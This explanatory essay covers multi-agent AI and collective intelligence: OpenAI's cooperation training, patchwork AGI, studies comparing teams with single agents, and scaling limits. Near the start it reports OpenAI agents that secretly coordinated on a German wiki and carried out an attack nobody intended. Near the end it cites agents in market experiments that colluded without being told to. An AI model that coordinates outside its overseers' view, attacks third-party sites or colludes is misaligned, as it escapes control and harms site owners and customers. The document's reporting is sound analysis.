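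Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the site by searching the internet for signs that agents were communicating through public pages. Gulf News reported more than 15,000 edits, while The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reported more than 18,000 posts. The researchers believed that the agents belonged to OpenAI, partly because about half the accounts had names that seemed to refer to the company. Anyone can choose such a name, but technical records of where the traffic came from also supported the conclusion.

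*OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the story on 5 September, the day after *Reuters* broke it, and said that companies had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had known about the wiki for weeks. Outsiders found this case only because they went looking, so nobody outside the AI companies can say how often agents organise themselves this way.

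### How OpenAI trained its agents to cooperate

OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools for sending messages and encouraging them to achieve goals together, so cooperation between them may not be "spontaneous". Noam Brown, who leads much of the company's research on groups of agents, described this training in interviews in September 2026, summarised by Understanding AI. He called the ability to work together "a very difficult thing to train".

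This had been an aim for at least two years. In September 2024 Brown was recruiting a team to work on it and described groups of agents as "a path to even better AI reasoning", according to The Decoder's *What comes after o1*. In June 2025 he compared the AI systems of the time to cavemen, because each worked alone, without cooperation or a civilisation to draw on.

In Brown's account of the earlier failures, OpenAI had trained its previous reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. The models seemed to prefer working by themselves. They were already good at mathematics and programming, so if cooperation came automatically with intelligence, they should have cooperated more readily. But Brown attributes the later success mainly to more general and more powerful models, so the training may not fully explain it.

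Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by putting equally capable models, some trained alongside other agents and some not, into a setting where cooperation would be useful but nobody mentions it. Nobody has published such a comparison for the models involved in July. De Marzo's experiments are a partial substitute, because they used models from before OpenAI's work on groups had produced results. Those models followed a majority without being told to, but following a majority is much simpler than dividing up work. The wiki is harder to interpret, because the researchers who found it thought its agents ran on a different model from the one used in July, and OpenAI has not explained how it trained that model.

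For July, at least, Brown's statement settles much of the question. A collie may astonish its owner by herding the children at a birthday party without instruction, but breeders spent generations producing dogs that herd. OpenAI likewise worked hard to produce models that would cooperate, so their disposition to cooperate was part of a grown intelligence and not an unplanned ability.

Nobody at OpenAI chose the message board, assigned the teams or wanted the attack, and the company had set up the exercise assuming that the agents would work separately. But its engineers had trained models to look for help from other agents, then relied on them not to do so when the task called for working alone. The engineers could have foreseen that agents might organise themselves, though not that they would use this particular board or how they would divide the work on it.

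Unlike Clarke's telephone network, each agent in both cases could already write programs and search the web before it exchanged any messages. Connecting the agents changed what they did with those abilities. It is a separate question whether it also let them solve problems that none could have solved alone.

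## Whether a group of agents could become more intelligent than its members, 2019–2026

The current prediction is that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. The agents would pass one another tasks, data and tools until together they could do anything a person can do. Vinge suggested in 1993 that large networks and their users might "wake up", but most members of the group now predicted would be programs that can already write software and search the web.

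### From services to a patchwork

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a forerunner of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, is more like an industry than the single agent with its own goals that researchers usually pictured. One service might translate and another might design circuits. Each receives a task with limits on time and resources, delivers a result and stops. Some services develop new ones, so the collection grows until it covers every task that people want done. The collection would then be general even if no single service was.

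Drexler's collection would be a grown intelligence, because it grows through additions that people ask for. Developments since 2019 partly contradict his picture, because a single language model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. But people mostly use these models as he described, by giving them a task and collecting the result.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability may first arise in a patchwork of agents with complementary skills, which they call *patchwork AGI*. They point out that an existing model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then blunder on an easy one. If different agents fail at different tasks, a group that sends each task to the right member will have fewer gaps than any one member.

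Their example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A takes the order and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together they can produce an analysis that none of the four could have produced alone.

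The agents in this example differ mainly in their tools, which makes the group's success less impressive. An owner who gave A a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code would not need the group, and many agents on sale in 2026 come with all three. The group would count as more intelligent than its members only if it could do something that a well-equipped member could not.

Tomašev and colleagues expect groups of agents to form anyway, because they are cheaper than a single large model. Suppose a large model costs ten cents a task, and a small one costs one cent but can handle only 90 of every 100 tasks. Sending all 100 to the large model costs $10. Sending it only the ten hard ones, and the rest to the small model, costs $1.90. They therefore expect businesses to buy many cheap specialists, along with software that routes each task to one of them. In this view, AGI is a "state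 of affairs", a mature economy of agents whose work people direct and check.

This is a good argument that such an economy will exist, but a weak argument that it will be more capable than its best member. In the example, the group can do exactly the same tasks as the large model at a lower price.

The agents also need a common way to communicate. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to standardise how agents connect to tools and data. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies find one another and hand over tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later. But if it becomes almost free, the network could grow dense before anyone builds safeguards for it.

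Someone could assemble a patchwork of agents on purpose. In the talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (2025), the DeepMind researcher Bullard proposes a mathematical framework for choosing which agents to combine for a task beyond any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a patchwork that forms unplanned, because the developers of a deliberate one would have a chance to build in safeguards. *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, compares the agents to natural swarms and suggests that general intelligence could arise from many narrow specialists without top-down design.

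### How anyone would recognise it

Because nobody releases an unplanned patchwork of agents, developers can't test it before release as they can a single model. Its abilities might build up slowly as agents join, or jump when someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks, much like the missing ingredient in Bostrom's scenario. Tomašev and colleagues therefore say that patchwork AGI has arrived when a network of agents routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental work.

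They suggest recording the hardest tasks that groups can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also map which agents exchange messages and look for stable, busy clusters that might serve as "intelligence cores". The map is the weakest of these three kinds of evidence. A cluster that processes payments would also be stable and busy, and on Moltbook, short chains of contacts linked most agents but produced little conversation.

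The main criterion is sensible, but it depends on what "alone" means. An agent that fails at a task in an hour may succeed in a week, or with a hundred times the computing power. A fair comparison must give the single agent the same tools and total computing power as the group, and enough time to use them. Otherwise a large group may pass only because it had more resources.

A group is harder to judge when some of its members are human. If a group of agents hires a chemist to run one experiment, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the goals and coordinate the work. If people set the goals, the group's general ability is unsurprising, because its human members already had it.

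The hypothesis is that general ability will appear in a group of agents before it appears in a single agent. It would be refuted if one agent could do the whole range of human mental work before any group of lesser agents could. But Tomašev and colleagues give no date and say only that AGI *may* arrive in this way, so for now their claim is more a warning than a forecast.

One of their premises has also weakened. They wrote that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, but in May 2026 METR put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As single agents improve, groups have less opportunity to reach general ability first.

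The Russian technology site iXBT covered the proposal on 1 December 2026 in *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* ("Google DeepMind scientists propose preparing a defence against collective superintelligence"). According to iXBT, the five researchers concede that there is no convincing evidence yet of a system with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and that AGI could still arrive as one model. They admit that nobody can yet trace agents' actions on the scale they propose, partly because people can copy or forge an agent's identifier. They want to write the rules now because groups of agents are already becoming more complicated.

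### Claims that it has already happened

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, place AI in a series of great transitions in the history of life, from single cells joining into bodies to the growth of human culture. They argue that these transitions were highly social and that the next one will be too. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", by which they mean that it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools.

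Two of the three had made a bolder claim in March. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write that the intelligence explosion is, in a very real sense, "already here". One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

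In their *Science* essay, Evans and colleagues draw their most original evidence from single models. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that these chains contain debate among several points of view, including questions and corrections. Models produce more of this debate when developers reward them only for correct answers, and deliberately encouraging it improved their accuracy.

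Disagreement therefore seems to help with reasoning. But a single model wrote every side of each argument, which suggests that one model can get some of the benefits of a group on its own. The finding is weak evidence that more powerful AI must come from many agents.

An October 2026 essay published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, makes the strongest claim, that a distributed superintelligence already exists. It argues that as models and agents spread and coordinate, they collectively acquire abilities that no single model has. It attributes much of AI's power to ordinary intelligence combined with machine advantages such as speed, ease of copying and a very large memory.

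Whether a group of agents counts as superintelligent depends on the definition. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes between a mind that thinks faster than people, a mind that thinks better, and a group of minds that together far outperforms them. On a loose reading of the third definition, the world economy has long qualified. Probably no single person knows how to make a pencil from scratch, including mining the graphite and smelting the metal for the saw that cuts the wood, yet factories make billions of them.

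To test the RAND claim, someone would have to name a task that the world's agents accomplish together but the best single agent could not accomplish with the same resources. If every use of AI counts as part of the superintelligence, nothing could show that it is absent. The idea that every agent is already a multitude has a similar problem, because if one model with a search engine counts as a society, any AGI would confirm the prediction. Bratton and colleagues also make a narrower, testable claim, which Neely reports, that well-organised groups can often outperform nominally smarter single models.

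### When teams beat single agents

The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* summarises 180 experiments in which researchers gave teams and single agents the same prompts, tools and number of tokens. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent, because its members could examine sales, costs and the market separately and then combine their findings. On planning tasks from the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Making one object uses up materials that a player may need for the next, so each step changes the situation, and the agents lost important details when they handed work over.

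Teams also completed less than a third as many tasks per token as single agents. When the members did not share information, errors built up as much as 17 times faster than with one agent. A central coordinator reduced this to about four times. Once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time, adding others helped little or made results worse.

A Stanford study, described in The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, tested whether teams of AI agents do better only because they use more computing power. The researchers gave single agents and five kinds of team the same amount of computing on problems that take several steps of reasoning. The single agent almost always did at least as well. Teams did better when the researchers had badly corrupted the text. Working in teams also helped weaker models more than stronger ones. If that pattern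 continues, the advantage of teams on such problems will shrink as models improve.

Stronger models may also help teams succeed where they used to fail. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished the game, a much longer task than the planning problems in the Google and MIT study. Nobody assigned them roles, but one took up toolmaking, another gathered food, and they warned one another of danger through the game's chat. It took them about 27 hours, 229 messages and 605 deaths. The result would show that the group had an ability its members lacked only if a single Argon agent failed with the same time and budget.

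In the clearest example of a group outdoing its members, each member does almost nothing. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that the company's AI laboratory built with the University of Texas at Austin. The system was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. MAKER made no errors in solving a version that takes over a million moves, whereas reasoning models working alone had failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

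In MAKER, several agents vote on each move until one choice has *k* more votes than any other. If each agent chooses the right move 99% of the time and otherwise always chooses the same wrong one, the probability that the wrong move wins is about (0.01/0.99)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *k* = 3, that is roughly one in a million, so the group has a 34% chance of making all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi without an error. With *k* = 4, the chance is 99%. A single agent without voting would have practically no chance.

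The calculation assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. If they all misread the same instruction, they will vote for the same wrong move no matter how many there are. The builders also had to know how to divide the puzzle into single moves, and few important problems can be divided so neatly.

### From ten agents to ten thousand

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes results for larger groups of agents. According to Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and adding more helped much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

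A simple example shows why the gains from adding agents might level off. Suppose each copy of an agent has a one in five chance of solving any problem in half of a test, and no chance on the other half. One agent scores 10% on average. If the group can recognise a correct answer when any member finds one, ten agents score about 45% and 100 agents score 50%. More copies cannot raise the score because none of them can solve the other half.

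Researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley released a paper on 17 September 2026 that further supports the idea of collective ability. They compared several kinds of team with single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and the teams still scored higher on certain tests. On one task, only the team ever finished. Teams helped most with long tasks where the agents could check their progress.

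This comes closest to meeting Tomašev's criterion, but it is only one task, and general intelligence would need a wide range of them. An agent can also fail at a long task because it loses track of its earlier work, and a better way of keeping notes might then let it finish alone.

The same month, OpenAI announced a far larger effort, in which it said 10,000 agents had worked together for a few days to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but it waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians before awarding the prize. The proof cannot have met those conditions yet, and the solution remains OpenAI's claim until independent mathematicians verify it.

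Even a correct proof would be weak evidence for the power of groups. Noam Brown of OpenAI said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and gave most of it to the unreleased model the agents ran on. OpenAI has an interest in advertising that model, but Brown also had reason to promote multi-agent research, his own field. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI did not know, because such runs were too expensive to repeat for comparison.

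### Stepping on toes

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, has used a formula from economics to estimate how much agents get in one another's way. In this formula, *N* agents working at the same time make progress as fast as *N*<sup>λ</sup> agents would if no effort were lost. Economists call λ (lambda) the "stepping on toes" parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the number of agents doubles the speed, and if λ is 0, extra agents add nothing. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a range similar to economists' estimates for human teams.

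| Agents | Speed compared with one agent, λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 126 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times |

At these rates, one agent would need between 300 days and about five years to match what 10,000 agents do in three days. The group would do between 16 and 100 times as much total work as the single agent to get the same result. These figures are only illustrative, since Ord's estimate was for a different model and may not hold for such a large group.

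The formula assumes that a single agent would eventually finish the task, so it measures speed. No value of λ can describe a task that a group finishes and a single agent never does, like the one in the Microsoft and Berkeley paper.

### Whether speed can turn into ability

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they are much less useful for solving harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI, rely on large gains from running many copies in parallel. When Naam extends the measured gains to a billion agents, they fall short of the gains those forecasts assume by orders of magnitude.

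Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like. A curve fitted to experiments with at most about a hundred agents could be badly wrong at a billion. Agents may also get better at sharing work, and he says he would revise his view if they did. Groups that kept solving harder problems as they grew past a hundred agents would be evidence against his view, if smaller groups failed at those problems even with extra time.

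He adds that the number of tokens OpenAI used per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. A large increase in AI activity can therefore produce a much smaller increase in research. The extra tokens were not necessarily wasted, since experiments also need chips to run on and agents can use tokens for other work.

Speed still matters, because many problems have deadlines. A group that finds a fault in a bank's software within an hour may be able to repair it before a thief exploits it. A single agent that takes a month to find the same fault would be too late, so for the bank, the group has an ability that the agent lacks.

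In AI research, faster work could lead more directly to greater ability. Agents that run experiments together do not become more intelligent, but their results can help engineers build a more intelligent model. Brown does not expect groups to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, though he does not rule out a threefold improvement. One limit is the time spent waiting for training runs. For example, a project might take nine months of work that agents can share and three months of training runs. If agents did their part 100 times faster, the project would still take just over three months, making it about four times as fast overall.

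The new ability would then belong to the next model rather than the group that helped develop it. This route might lead to superintelligence, but it would make patchwork AGI less likely, because a single model could reach general ability before any group of weaker models did.

### Groups nobody planned

Nearly all of this evidence comes from groups for which researchers chose the members and the goal, and usually also how the agents would coordinate. The experiments show that a group can outdo its members, but that much depends on its organisation. In the Google and MIT experiments, the same models helped or hindered one another depending on the task and the organisation of the team, which supports Minsky's view that parts produce intelligence only in the right arrangement.

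A group might organise itself well, as the agents on July's message board did to some extent. But those agents were mostly copies of one model, working on similar tasks for one company. Agents on the open internet have different owners, who may want opposite things, and some of the agents may be built to deceive.

Tomašev and colleagues think markets could coordinate such agents. An agent can use prices to decide which service is worth buying, even if no agent understands the whole economy. A market would also select for combinations of agents that customers pay for. Customers usually want a particular job done, such as writing a financial report or repairing a program. This favours many small groups that each do one job well, with no obvious reason to combine into a system that can do everything.

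One exception would be an agent that accepts any job and hires others to do the parts it cannot, as a building contractor does. Customers would probably pay for that, and enough good contractors could amount to patchwork AGI. But a company would have built and sold the contractor for its general ability, so the result would be a grown intelligence, although its makers might not foresee everything it could do.

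Groups can also acquire traits that nobody wanted without becoming more intelligent than their members. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), which takes up the patchwork scenario, cites market experiments in which agents divided up products among themselves or reduced competition without being told to collude. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, so a test of one agent alone could have missed the problem. Merchants have fixed prices for centuries with ordinary human intelligence, and groups of agents could do similar harm long before they reached general ability.
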